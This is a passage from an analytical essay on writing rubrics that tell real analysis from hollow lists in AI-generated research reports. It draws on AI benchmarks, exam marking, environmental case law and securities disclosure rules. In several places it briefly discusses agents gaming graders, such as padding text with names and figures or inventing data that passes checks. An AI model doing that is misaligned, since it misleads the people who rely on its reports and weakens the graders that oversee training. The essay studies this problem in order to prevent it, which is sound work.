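Benchmark scores give little idea of what thin treatment looks like. In *Writing literature reviews with AI*, Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026) read such texts closely instead. They collected 280 papers on how food systems change, a subject they know well, and asked Claude for reviews of about 1,500 words. Claude selected 31 papers as the most relevant for the first review, and the researchers chose 31 for the second. Only six papers were on both lists. The researchers edited the second review by hand and then made three more versions with Claude, for six reviews in total.

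The researchers found that the two unedited reviews, which seemed competent at first, often said what a paper was about without saying what it had found. According to the first review, for example, one author "identifies how learning and innovation networks across Europe frame adaptation strategies". A reader learns that the networks matter, but not what they do or how much difference they make. The first review also sorted papers into categories and joined them with connecting phrases, but didn't explain how one idea had led to another or why findings differed.

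The first review also called for future research on power and on the experience of poorer countries. The second review, written from the other set of papers, showed that researchers had already studied those subjects extensively, so the gap was only in the papers Claude had selected. A false gap like this is more misleading than a vague one because it looks like a properly handled limitation, and only someone who already knew the literature would notice the error.

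Precise statements could mislead as well. The second review correctly reported that nature conservation brings in less than 10 per cent of income for 81 per cent of the Dutch farms taking part in it. It concluded that these figures cast doubt on whether markets can make farming sustainable. The original paper uses the same figures to argue that subsidies have been essential to keep farmers doing this work. Because the passage has a number, a source and a conclusion, a grader could easily decide that it addresses the economics of conservation, and would have to read the original paper to catch the problem.

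The second review also left out 11 of its 31 papers. One of the researchers spent eight hours finding the gaps and adding the missing work, which they say is longer than drafting a review from existing notes would normally take. The edited review was more than twice as long as the original.

The extra length suggests that thin treatment can result from a lack of space. A 1,500-word review of 31 papers has about 48 words for each, even without an introduction or any comparison between them. An expert would struggle to report each paper's findings in that space. Lahlou and colleagues acknowledge that the word limit may have led to vague statements. Vagueness recurred, but they say that most of the points in the second review were precise and informative.

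The study covers one subject and relies mainly on a Claude 4 model, and the researchers knew how each version had been made. It can't show how often AI-written reviews have these faults, but it does show that a reader who doesn't know the subject, as is often the case with graders, could miss them.

### Possible causes

These studies can't show whether the cause is gaming or inability, because none of them varied how the agents were trained or what they were rewarded for. A few results are relevant to more ordinary explanations, such as reading too little or organising the work badly.

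In *RubricAtlas*, Claude's agent opened about 50 web pages per report and Gemini's opened only 5. On the same task, agents that opened more pages tended to write more complete analyses, but the correlation was weak (0.24 with one grader and 0.16 with the other). They also wrote longer reports, so their analyses may not be more complete because of the reading itself. The OPPO team also links shallow analysis to poor searching, again based on a correlation.

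*DEER* suggests that searching can make the analysis worse. It tested three models both as research agents and on their own with time to reason but no web access.

| | Analysis, no web access | Analysis, research agent | Reliable claims, no web access | Reliable claims, research agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 5.32 | 4.80 | 1.14 | 6.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.74 | 5.56 | 2.30 | 5.90 |
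| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.70 | 5.31 | 2.27 | 5.96 |

Without the web, all three scored slightly higher for analysis but far lower for reliable claims and citations. The researchers suggest that material from many sources can blur the question and the structure of the argument. If so, part of the problem is how agents handle the material they find, rather than a basic inability to analyse. But an argument is easier to keep tidy when it doesn't have to fit the evidence, and the grader may have rewarded tidiness. The tasks also started out as exam questions, which a model can often reason about from memory. The hospital's question is different because nobody could find the problem with shift swaps without looking at the ward records.

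The way an agent organises its work also affects its score. Meituan's researchers ran the same model in two ways. In the simpler one, it searched the web and then wrote the report. In the other, several copies of the model planned the report together, separate copies researched and wrote each section, and others edited the result. On Sharma and colleagues' benchmark, the first arrangement scored 60.3 and the second 71.9. Since the model was the same, the gain suggests that some failures come from how developers use the model, not from the architectural limits that Sharma and colleagues blamed.

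However, better organisation may improve breadth more than depth. Meituan's team simplified one stage at a time in a later version. Cutting back planning, the stage that decides what a report will cover, lowered the score on the same benchmark by 4.7 points. Giving the whole report to one researcher instead of several lowered it by only 0.7.

*DRBench Pro* found a similar imbalance when it tested Qwen3.8 Max in two setups. The model scored 31.1 for breadth and 44.1 for depth with its own web search, and 46.6 and 50.4 in the researchers' framework, where it worked from a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Breadth rose by 15.5 points and depth by 6.3. The two scales aren't directly comparable, and because depth here means following chains of facts, even the smaller gain may not reflect better analysis. A client who pays for a more elaborate agent may therefore get a report that lists more risks but explains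 the most important one little better.

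## How do examiners, courts and securities regulators tell a list from an analysis?

People were judging documents with required elements long before research agents began writing them. Examiners mark essays, judges review environmental impact statements, and securities regulators read companies' descriptions of their risks. Writers in each field learned that listing the required elements might be enough, and readers had to decide when a list was not enough.

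### Listing and connecting in exam answers

In 1982 the education researchers John Biggs and Kevin Collis published SOLO (Structure of the Observed Learning Outcome), a scale for the structure of students' answers. As Glessmer (2014) explains, a *unistructural* answer names one important aspect of the subject, a *multistructural* answer lists several without connecting them, and a *relational* answer combines them. The scale also has a *prestructural* level for answers that miss the point and an *extended abstract* level for those that apply the reasoning to new cases.

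The hospital's generic risk passage is multistructural because it lists data security, staff resistance and integration without connecting them. The passage on shift swaps covers only one risk, but it is relational because it connects the paper trades to the problem they cause, and that problem to the advice. SOLO describes only how the parts of an answer connect, not whether the answer is true.

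Evidence on whether markers agree about SOLO levels is thin. *On the reliability of applying educational taxonomies* (Coleman, 2017) found 21 studies of such scales, only two of which used SOLO. In one, two trained raters' levels correlated at 0.60 for 17 students' term papers and 0.66 for 11 students' answers to case studies. In the other, a researcher and a teacher discussed the marking beforehand, but their levels for 79 students' answers correlated at only 0.49. Researchers usually want at least 0.70. The first two samples are too small to support firm conclusions, but the 95 per cent interval for the third runs from about 0.30 to 0.64, so its correlation probably does fall short of 0.70.

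Exam boards also try to tell candidates how much analysis they expect through the *command word* in each question. AQA's *Command words*, which draws on the English exam regulator's official list, defines "identify" as naming or otherwise characterising something, "explain" as setting out purposes or reasons, and "evaluate" as judging from the available evidence. These roughly correspond to naming an element, reasoning about it and reaching a conclusion.

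Other command words are less helpful. AQA defines "discuss" as presenting key points about different ideas, or an idea's strengths and weaknesses, and "analyse" as separating information into components and identifying their characteristics. A list of risks under subheadings could arguably satisfy both definitions. The number of marks matters too. Cambridge OCR's *How important are command words* tells teachers that "explain" calls for a different answer for two marks than for six.

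Even specialists can disagree about what a question demands. In one study that Coleman reviews, 21 pharmacy teachers used Bloom's taxonomy, a scale that runs from recall to evaluation, to sort six questions by the level of thinking required. The questions came from a website, where each was written for a specific level. The teachers' agreement was 0.25, where 1 is perfect and 0.667 is the usual minimum. Six questions is a very small sample, and most studies of Bloom's taxonomy report better agreement. Still, a client who changes "mentions risks" to "discusses risks" in a rubric can't be sure that every grader will read it as a demand for analysis.

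### Marking by points and marking by levels

Examiners in England use two main kinds of mark scheme for written answers. A *points-based* scheme lists statements that earn credit, and the examiner generally gives one mark for each that appears. A *levels-based* scheme describes several standards of answer, each worth a range of marks, and the examiner chooses the one that best fits the answer.

Bramley (2009), in *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement*, reproduces a points-based scheme for a three-mark geography question on why Botswana has a higher death rate than the United States. The scheme lists eight acceptable ideas, including better health care, better diet and cleaner water in the United States, and gives a mark for each of three ideas "or development". A candidate can therefore get full marks by naming three causes without developing any of them.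 That is reasonable for three marks, but in a twenty-mark question the same method would reward a longer list. An examiner marking by levels could instead reserve the top band for a connected argument.

Bramley analysed over 114,000 pairs of marks from 38 public examinations, in which a senior examiner had re-marked a sample of each team member's work. On points-based questions, the two examiners gave exactly the same mark 96.7 per cent of the time when one mark was available and 85.0 per cent when six were. Marking by levels leaves more to judgement, but median agreement was the same under both methods for questions worth five to nine marks and higher under levels for questions worth ten or more.

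That result is encouraging for anyone who wants to grade analysis, but the long levels-based questions came mostly from a few subjects. Bramley also suggests that senior examiners may let a colleague's essay mark stand unless they seriously disagree with it, which would make agreement look better than it is.

Increasing agreement between markers can also reduce *validity*, meaning how well the marks measure what the question was supposed to test. An exam board could, for example, increase agreement by accepting only one of several good answers. According to *Standardisation methods, mark schemes* (2014), a literature review by the exam regulator Ofqual, some researchers would rather a mark scheme state the principle for awarding credit than try to anticipate every possible answer.

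*Marking consistency metrics*, by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, estimates how often candidates receive the overall qualification grade that senior examiners' marks would have given them. The probability ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. In every qualification, more than 95 per cent of candidates got that grade or the one next to it. The measure is strict because it allows only one correct mark per answer, whereas Ofqual's *Opportunities for improving quality of marking* notes that examiners can legitimately differ over what an answer implies or what a question is meant to assess. A research report resembles an English essay more than a mathematics paper, so developers who grade reports for overall quality should expect a good deal of legitimate disagreement.

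### Spotting a legal issue and arguing it

Law examiners see the difference between naming an issue and analysing it in almost every script. American law students learn to state the issue, give the rule, apply it to the facts and draw a conclusion. A student who writes "there may be a question of negligence" has named the issue. The analysis comes in the third step, when the student says which facts show that somebody was careless.

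In *SoK*, a review of how people and language models grade legal answers, Nagl (2026) compares giving credit for spotted issues, bare results and arguments, and recommends giving it for arguments. Credit for bare results rewards guessing and penalises students who reach a different but defensible answer. German examination law forbids examiners to mark such an answer as wrong. By the same reasoning, a grader should accept an agent's advice to reject the nurse-scheduling software instead of trying it on two wards, if the agent argues for it properly from the ward records.

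Law examiners don't agree closely when they work alone. In a 1968 study that Nagl cites, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, compared with 0.96 for the average of all 17. By the standard formula for combining graders, two professors would reach about 0.73 and five about 0.87. In a more recent German study, 15 or 16 examiners marked each of 15 mock-exam scripts with a model solution but no points scheme. On a scale of 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on average.

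Graders agree more when the expected answer is broken into steps with points attached. In another German mock exam, the spread between graders was 5.25 points without such a scheme and 2.94 with one. Nagl gives no separate figures for spotting issues and for arguing them, so it isn't clear how much less examiners would agree if they credited only arguments. Experts agree almost perfectly on yes-or-no criteria, but Nagl warns that coarse verdicts produce agreement partly by discarding information.

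One study in the review suggests that a points scheme can miss differences in quality. For 30 legal tasks, researchers prompted AI to write answers at three levels of quality, and practising lawyers judged them. When the lawyers compared answers in pairs, their judgements correlated at 0.91 with the intended order, but when they scored the answers against rubrics, the correlation was only 0.15. The rubrics may have been poor, since nobody had checked them against graded answers. Real answers also differ in more ways than these did.

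In the second, a language model graded three AI-written judgments from a Polish professional exam, using the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100. The human committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, with scores of 8 to 37. The committee could fail a judgment for a single error, but in the model's grading the other points apparently outweighed it.

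### The "hard look" at environmental impact statements

The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to prepare an environmental impact statement before they approve major projects. The statement must cover the project's significant environmental effects, alternatives to it and ways to reduce the harm (*mitigation*). In early environmental cases, judges such as Harold Leventhal and J. Skelly Wright insisted that agencies take a "hard look" at the consequences, and courts have used the phrase ever since.

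The Supreme Court explained what this means for mitigation in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The Forest Service wanted to permit a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in Washington State. Its environmental impact statement had almost 150 pages and 12 appendices. In it, the agency compared five levels of development and warned that wood smoke from new houses would pollute the valley. It suggested that the county could limit fireplaces and wood stoves, but described its mitigation proposals as conceptual. An appeals court had ruled that the agency needed a complete mitigation plan.

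The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. An agency must discuss mitigation in enough detail to show that it has fairly evaluated the environmental consequences, but it doesn't have to adopt a mitigation plan. The law is meant to prevent uninformed decisions, but it still allows unwise ones. Judges can therefore reject a statement for poor analysis without deciding whether the ski resort is a good idea, just as a law examiner can grade an argument without agreeing with its conclusion.

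*Neighbors of Cuddy Mountain v. United States Forest Service* (1998), an appeals ruling printed in the Environmental Law Reporter, shows how a list fails this test. The Forest Service planned to sell 18.8 million board feet of timber in Idaho and admitted that logging would wash sediment into three creeks where redband trout lived. It proposed to mitigate this by improving fish habitat in other streams, for example by fencing cattle away from the banks and removing barriers to fish. It said these measures "can be effective but cannot be quantified with present data".

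The court repeated its earlier rule that a "mere listing" of mitigation measures isn't enough. It found that the agency hadn't said which measures, if any, would reduce sediment in the three affected creeks, or whether it would carry any of them out. The agency also hadn't estimated how well the measures would work or given a reasoned explanation of why it couldn't.

The rejected passage named types of project and two rivers where work could take place, but it failed because none of these details concerned the creeks that the logging would damage. The agency made a similar mistake with a precise figure. It reported that 79 acres of old forest would remain after the sale, just above a minimum of 75, but it had measured the sale area, while its own forest plan required a minimum within each area where a pair of woodpeckers might live.

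The judges held that describing the combined effect of several timber sales with phrases such as "some risk" was not a "hard look" unless the agency justified the lack of better information. A writer who can't estimate something can therefore still meet the standard by explaining why.

Courts have accepted other statements. In *Okanogan Highlands Alliance v. Williams*, as summarised by LexPlug, the Forest Service had used computer models to predict effects on water quality and identified particular treatment technologies, which the court found went far beyond a mere listing. Judges also assess the elements separately. In *Great Basin Resource Watch v. BLM*, about a proposed molybdenum mine in Nevada, the Ninth Circuit accepted the discussion of mitigation but found the analysis of cumulative air pollution deficient.

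It is hard to know how consistently judges apply the test, because no one gives the same impact statement to many courts and compares their rulings. In the ski resort and timber cases, a lower court approved the statement and an appeals court then rejected it. But appeals are a biased sample, since the losing side is more likely to appeal when the outcome is in doubt. The courts in the ski resort case also disagreed mainly about what the law required, so that case provides little evidence about whether judges who share a standard would apply it alike.

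The standard has since become more lenient. In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled on an 88-mile railway in Utah's Uinta Basin. All eight participating justices agreed that the lower court had been wrong to require an analysis of separate projects upstream and downstream of the line, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion also requires courts to give agencies "substantial deference" on both the scope and the content of an impact statement, according to Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025). The law firm Hogan Lovells adds that Kavanaugh urged agencies to stop producing such long statements.

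The justices disagreed about how much the decision changed. Kavanaugh called it a "course correction of sorts", according to the law firm Fredrikson, while Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote separately that the result followed from existing precedent. The decision didn't depend on a list of mitigation measures, so the rule against a mere listing may well survive. But a judge who has to defer on content can less easily reject a thin discussion. The complaint about length is also partly justified, because an agency that fears losing in court can protect itself by covering every conceivable effect, which leaves readers to find the important ones.

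### Risk factors that any company could publish

US securities rules address generic text more directly. Item 105 of Regulation S-K, as the Securities and Exchange Commission amended it in 2020, requires public companies to describe the main risks of investing in them and explain concisely how each risk affects the company or its securities. It discourages listing risks that could apply to any company. A company that lists them anyway must put them at the end of the risk section, under the heading "General Risk Factors". The hospital's generic passage would belong under that heading.

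Companies still have reasons to write such passages. Investors can sue over a risk that a company failed to disclose, which can be expensive if the risk materialises, and adding a dull paragraph costs almost nothing. A 1995 federal law also protects some forecasts if "meaningful cautionary statements" accompany them. Liability can therefore encourage breadth, much as a yes-or-no check does.

Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, measured how specific companies' risk-factor sections are. They used software to count names of people, places and organisations, dates, percentages and sums of money, then divided the count by the number of words. When companies filed more specific sections, the stock market reacted more strongly, and analysts were better able to assess the companies' underlying risk. These correlations suggest that investors learn something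 from specific disclosures, though companies that write specifically may also differ in other ways.

The measure works only if writers aren't trying to score well on it. The invented sentence "Risks include the March 2024 breach at Rotaline, its Denver office and a $200,000 shortfall" has four countable items in 15 words, which is extremely specific by this measure, but it explains nothing. The most important sentence in the hospital's analysis has no countable items. It says that nurses trade shifts on paper and that the software would have no record of those trades. An agent rewarded for this kind of specificity would learn to insert names and amounts, just as naming a concrete item already raises scores on medical rubrics. Names may be a fair sign of analysis in companies' filings because the authors had no such score to maximise.

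### What carries over to grading AI reports

The Idaho ruling provides the most useful test, which is whether the writer has tied each measure to the particular harm and either estimated the measure's effect or explained why no estimate is possible. An agent that proposed staff training to fix unrecorded swaps would have to say roughly how many more swaps nurses would then record, or what the hospital would need to find out to make an estimate. The test is demanding, but a grader can apply it without deciding whether training is a good idea, and it can be the basis for a written criterion.

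Developers of AI graders could also easily copy the way exam boards check their own markers. Rhead and colleagues describe *seeding*, in which senior examiners mark some answers in advance and the board mixes them into each examiner's work, typically as about 5 per cent of the total. Examiners don't know which answers these are, and those whose marks differ too much from the agreed ones get guidance or have to stop marking. A developer could seed an AI grader's work with reports whose risk sections are deliberately hollow. The seeds would need to include difficult cases, otherwise a grader that rejects only obvious padding would look more reliable than it is.

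Expert readers are harder to replace. In the Idaho case, the Forest Service quoted its own forest plan but left out the phrase about woodpecker ranges. The judges noticed only because they had the plan. The record also included comments from the agency's own experts, who said the proposed measures were too general to assess. A language model given only the finished report would have neither the plan nor the comments, and would treat the 79 acres as careful analysis.

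Human institutions also expect some of their first judgements to be wrong, and let people challenge them. By Dennis Sherwood's count, reported by EdCentral, about 330,000 challenges to school exam grades in 2024 uncovered 220,000 marking errors and changed almost 75,000 grades. Candidates presumably challenge the grades they find most suspicious, so these figures don't give the overall error rate, but they show that many mistakes can get past trained examiners. When a grader wrongly passes a section without substance during training, nobody has a reason to appeal, because the model that wrote it is rewarded for it.

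Appeals would be too slow for training a model. The Forest Service published its first statement on the Idaho sale in 1990, and the court rejected the analysis in 1998. Loggers had finished about 30 per cent of the work before anyone sued. A model in training may need thousands of verdicts a day, so an expert could review only a small sample.

Graders have less reason to adopt deference than any other part of the courts' approach. Judges defer to a federal agency partly because it employs specialists and answers to elected officials. A research agent has no comparable standing, and it can't be sued or voted out if its advice is bad. A hospital that loses money on software it bought on the agent's advice bears the loss itself.

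## How can a criterion be written so that a mention fails it?

The judges in the Idaho timber case could reject a list of mitigation measures because their rule required more than a list. A rubric needs a similar requirement. If a criterion requires only that the report discuss risks, even a strict grader has to pass a report that names two of them in a sentence.

### Four criteria for the hospital's report

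For each element the hospital requires, the table gives a typical presence check, a sentence that passes it, and a criterion that the same sentence fails.

| Element | Presence check | Sentence that passes it | Rewritten criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | The report discusses the risks of the purchase. | "The purchase carries risks, including data security concerns and staff resistance." | The report calculates, from the hospital's own records, how large its main risk must be to reverse the recommendation. |
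| Limitations | The report acknowledges its limitations. | "This analysis relies on publicly available information." | The report explains whether a weakness in its evidence makes the estimated saving too high or too low. |
| Alternatives | The report considers alternatives to the purchase. | "Other vendors offer similar products." | The report estimates how much of the saving the hospital could get without buying the software. |
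| Stakeholders | The report identifies the main stakeholders. | "Stakeholders include nurses, managers and patients." | The report explains what a group able to stop the purchase would lose by it. |

The sentence on risks fails the new criterion because it contains no threshold and no way to calculate one. The sentence on limitations fails because relying on public information could push the estimate either way, so the director can't tell whether to expect more or less than $200,000.

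"Other vendors offer similar products" fails because it gives no estimate. The list of stakeholders fails because it doesn't include anything they would lose. The earlier examples that address each element would pass. They give a break-even point of about 890 unrecorded swaps, explain why the estimated saving is probably too high, give the saving available from the existing spreadsheet, and state that night staff, whose union must agree, would lose the freedom to trade shifts.

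Each rewritten criterion asks for a result that the agent can hardly reach without doing the analysis. None contains the answer, so the hospital could show them to the agent without revealing the figure of 890. If the rubric's author has already worked out that figure, they can put it in a note that only the grader sees.

The criterion should also use a verb such as "calculates", "estimates" or "asks for", which describes something that is either on the page or not. Verbs such as "considers", "discusses" and "addresses" leave the grader to decide how much is enough. In an example from *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026), a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent operation and whether the schedule varies by region. A remark that guidelines differ between regions can pass if the answer must "consider" the patient's location, but it fails if the answer must "ask for" the location,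 because a grader can see that there is no question.

A demanding criterion can also fail good work. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls a criterion *rigid* if it is stricter or narrower than the task requires. The criterion on alternatives would be rigid if an agent had good reason to dismiss every alternative without estimating what any of them would cost. The criterion on risks needs a similar exception. Under the Idaho ruling, a writer who can't estimate the risk may instead explain why.

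Better wording may not be enough when developers use the rubric for training. Fan and Yoon's method revises unclear criteria while a model trains, and it changed 45 per cent of the criteria in its HealthBench training set. When they retrained the original model on the finished rubric, it scored 9.04 for accuracy on difficult HealthBench questions, compared with 8.83 before any training and 10.56 after ordinary training on the unrevised rubric. Revising the criteria during training gave 13.02, but that method also changed how the grader gave credit. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences could be partly due to chance.

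### Three tests for a passage

A rubric's author can check a draft criterion by asking three questions about a passage that would pass it:

- Would the passage fit unchanged in a report on another subject?
- Does it give a reason or a size?
- Would the conclusion change, or lose support, without it?

These tests come from reasoning about the definition of an addressed element, not from experiments. The table applies them to five sentences from the hospital's report.

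| Sentence | Specific to this case | Gives a reason or size | Bears on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The hospital should monitor these risks closely." | No | No | No |
| "Risks include unrecorded shift swaps and the vendor's 2024 breach." | Yes | No | No |
| "The vendor's 2024 breach exposed 40,000 records." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "This risk is serious enough to delay the decision." | No | No | Yes |
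| "At $900 a shift, with one swap in four leaving a gap, the purchase stops paying for itself at about 890 swaps." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For each test, the table includes a sentence that passes it but gives the director no useful information. For instance, "Serious enough to delay the decision" passes the third test but is a bare assertion. A criterion is safe only if it requires a passage to pass all three tests.

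The US securities rule against listing risks that could apply to any company is close to the first test. Fan and Yoon use a related idea in training, pairing each medical question with a copy in which one important fact has changed, such as the patient's age from 40 to 60. Each copy gets its own version of the rubric, so an answer that ignores age can't satisfy both versions of a criterion that depends on it. The same method would work for the hospital if someone changed the number of swaps in the ward records from 1,200 to 200 and checked whether the agent's risk section changed. Fan and Yoon included the paired questions in every version of their method that they compared, so their results don't show how much the pairing helps.

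The second test resembles the Idaho court's demand for an estimate or an explanation. It also overlaps with a scale for generated reports in *CogGen* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which defines depth partly by causal explanation.

The third test needs the words "or lose support" because careful analysis sometimes shows that a risk doesn't matter. Suppose the agent finds that the vendor's breach affected only its payroll product, which the hospital isn't buying. Deleting that finding from the report wouldn't reverse the recommendation, but it would leave unanswered a question that a sensible director is likely to ask.

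None of the three tests detects falsehood. An agent that invented the 1,200 swaps would pass them all.

### Splitting a criterion brings the list back

It is tempting to turn "addresses the main risk" into a series of small checks. A rubric could ask separately whether the report names a specific risk, gives its cause, includes a figure, proposes a response and connects the risk to the recommendation. Each check is clear and easy to grade. This sentence passes all five:

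> Paper trading left 1,200 shift swaps unrecorded last year, a risk that supports a trial on two wards.

The agent's 18-word sentence names a cause, a number and a response, but the agent hasn't worked out whether 1,200 swaps are too many. With 200 swaps, the gaps would have cost about $45,000 and the purchase would still have made sense, yet the same sentence with "200" in it would also have passed all five checks. If each check is worth a point, the hollow sentence now earns five points instead of one.

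Putting all five demands into one criterion has the opposite weakness. Aich and colleagues count such bundles among their nine faults because graders can't give partial credit consistently. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the largest source of wrong credit was graders accepting just one part of a compound criterion. To avoid both problems, the criterion's author can ask for the one result that depends on all the steps. An agent can't give a sound break-even point without identifying the risk, counting how often it arises and putting a price on it. If there is no such result, the criterion's author can keep the small checks and give credit only if the report passes all of them.

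Results from *DEER* also give little reason to expect that finer criteria will bring depth. As described earlier, detailed items alone didn't bring graders' scores closer to experts' ratings, but task-specific expert guidance did. With 45 reports, the small drop from 0.66 to 0.64 could easily be chance. The benchmark also measured how well five grading models agreed with one another, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

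| What the graders had | Correlation with experts | Agreement among graders |
|---|---|---|
| One overall question | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Broad dimensions | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Detailed items as well | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Expert guidance as well | 0.73 | 0.55 |

Two experts' ratings of the same report had a correlation of 0.81, and even the best version fell short of that. Dividing quality into dimensions made the graders agree less, and the detailed items barely made up for the loss. The guidance, by contrast, lists what an adequate report on each task should contain. An expert in the field wrote the list as statements that a grader could check against the text, and a second expert reviewed it. For the hospital, it would include the fact that paper swaps threaten the saving and roughly where the break-even point lies. A grader may be able to judge an analysis only if someone has told it what a good one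 would find.

### Ways to record the difference

A criterion that demands analysis doesn't by itself specify how the grader should record a passage that falls short. The table below shows the verdicts a careful grader might give under three methods when the criterion requires the report to calculate how many unrecorded swaps would eliminate the saving.

| What the report contains | Yes or no | Three levels | Coverage, satisfaction, support |
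|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about swaps | No | Not met | 0, 0, 0 |
| "Unrecorded swaps could be costly." | No | Partly met | 0, 0, 0 |
| The calculation, with a nurse at $90 instead of $900 | No | Partly met | 1, 0, 0 |
| The calculation, with invented swap records | Yes | Met | 1, 1, 0 |
| The correct calculation | Yes | Met | 1, 1, 1 |

**A strict yes or no** gives a mention no credit, but records it the same way as an omission. This matters little if the hospital only wants a score, but it matters more to a developer, because an agent that never mentions swaps needs a different fix from one that mentions them without developing them.

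A three-level scale distinguishes a mention from an omission but gives it the same score as an arithmetic error. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use 0, 0.5 and 1 only for criteria that need judgement. Where the answer contains a checkable value, a language model extracts the value without seeing the target, and a program compares the two. They forbid turning a judgement into a yes or no for the program to check. Their tasks combine images and text, but the method would suit the break-even figure. The model would find "890" in the report, and the program would accept any value within a set range.

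A developer can also record the middle level without giving credit for it. *DR3-Eval* (Xie, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agent-written reports, has a grader mark each expected insight as fully, partly or not covered, and counts only full coverage towards the score. A mention then adds nothing to the score, but the developer can still see how often mentions occur.

Fan and Yoon give each criterion **three separate scores**. Coverage measures whether the answer contains the required information or action, satisfaction measures whether it meets the requirement, and support measures whether the answer and the permitted evidence back it up. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and the criterion gets the lowest of the three. This is the only method in the table that singles out the invented records, if the grader can see the real ones. It doesn't help if the criterion is weak. The hospital's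 generic passage would score 1 on all three for "discusses the risks of the purchase", because it does discuss them and what it says is true.

When Fan and Yoon removed the coverage and support checks, a small trained model scored 1.2 points lower on difficult HealthBench questions and 2.6 points lower on questions about dental X-rays. This suggests that the checks help modestly in medicine, though these results also come from single runs.

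*DEER* has a grader score each report from 1 to 10 on 101 items. These include **coverage items**, on whether required components are present and fully addressed, and **quality items**, on how well the writer has handled them. High coverage with low quality would suggest a hollow section, but the two scores overlap because "fully addressed" involves some judgement of quality. The items are also the same for every task, so the expert guidance has to supply task-specific details such as shift swaps.

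**An overall depth scale** resembles the levels examiners use to grade essays. One grader reads the whole report and judges its analysis, so a calculation that runs across several sections can get credit. But the score doesn't show where the report is weak. A report with an excellent analysis of costs and an empty risk section might get the same 7 out of 10 as one that is moderately good throughout.

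Xie and colleagues scored reports with both a yes-or-no checklist and an overall score for depth. They ran the same agent with eight language models on 100 tasks. The results for five of the models, when the agent had the largest set of documents to search, were as follows.

| Model | Checklist | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 88.5 | 72.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 88.1 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5 | 67.4 |
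| GPT-4.1 | 82.7 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74.7 | 58.0 |

A share of items passed and a grader's opinion of depth are on different scales, so the gap of 16 to 19 points doesn't prove that the reports were broad but shallow. The rankings are more informative, with a rank correlation of 0.95 between the two scores across all eight models. The depth scale therefore added very little to a comparison of models. The correlation is close to the 0.93 between coverage and reasoning in *CompareDR* and far above the 0.24 between checklist and depth in the OPPO team's study. GPT-5.1 gave both scores here, and a good impression of a report may have raised both. A second score is most likely to be useful if it comes from a different grader or refers to a particular element.

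### The case for yes or no

Yes-or-no criteria have a practical advantage because people can dispute the results. If the grader decides that the report gives no break-even point, the agent's developer can point to the sentence that gives one. Graded scales seem fairer to partly finished work, but a score of 6 out of 10 for depth is hard to refute.

Rubrics can also help graders ignore appearances. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers to general tasks such as chat and coding, favouring pairs that would mislead a careless judge, for instance because the worse answer was at least 50 per cent longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. Without a rubric, many model judges picked the better answer less than half the time. Judges that wrote their own rubrics first were right about 58 per cent of the time, and accuracy was 27 points higher with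 rubrics written by people than with the models' own.

The human rubrics had 2 to 10 yes-or-no items, each with one requirement. Two people drafted each rubric from the task alone, without seeing any answers, and a senior reviewer merged the drafts. The items included requirements that the task only implied. For example, a walking tour for elderly visitors needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if the task doesn't mention them. The experiment shows that a short list of yes-or-no questions can identify substance when people choose the questions well. It doesn't show that yes-or-no scoring is better than a three-level scale, because it compares rubric authors, not scales.

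People who favor yes-or-no grading usually cite Sharma and colleagues, who measured agreement between people and grading models on agents' reports. Agreement was 0.72 to 0.76 with two grading levels and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without making the scores more discriminating. But the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

| Person's verdict | Grader: met | Grader: partly met | Grader: not met |
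|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 38 | 8 | 4 |
| Partly met | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| Not met | 5 | 6 | 19 |

The measure that Sharma and colleagues use, macro-F1, starts with a score for each verdict:

F1 = 2 × (times both gave the verdict) ÷ (times the person gave it + times the grader gave it)

The F1 score for "met" is 2 × 38 ÷ (50 + 52), or 0.75. The score is 0.26 for "partly met" and 0.64 for "not met". Macro-F1 is the average of the three, 0.55. Merging "partly met" with "not met" removes the low middle score and turns the 12 cases in which one judge chose "partly met" and the other chose "not met" into agreements. The two remaining scores are 0.75 and 0.73, so macro-F1 rises to 0.74, calculated from the unrounded scores.

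Agreement rises from 0.55 to 0.74, much as in the real data, although nobody has changed a verdict. Part of the rise comes from chance, because two people who guess will agree more often when they have fewer options. Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for chance, rises about half as much in the example, from 0.38 to 0.48. So the middle verdict is probably harder to agree on, but the published gap of nearly 0.2 exaggerates the difficulty.

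Sharma and colleagues counted partly met criteria as failures, so a mention that the grader marked as partly met earned nothing. This shows that a two-level score need not reward mentions. Their graders could choose a middle option, though, and a grader that can only answer yes or no might be more lenient toward a near miss. Offering three levels and merging the lower two afterwards avoids that risk and keeps the two-level score.

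### Examples help, but automatic elaboration can do harm

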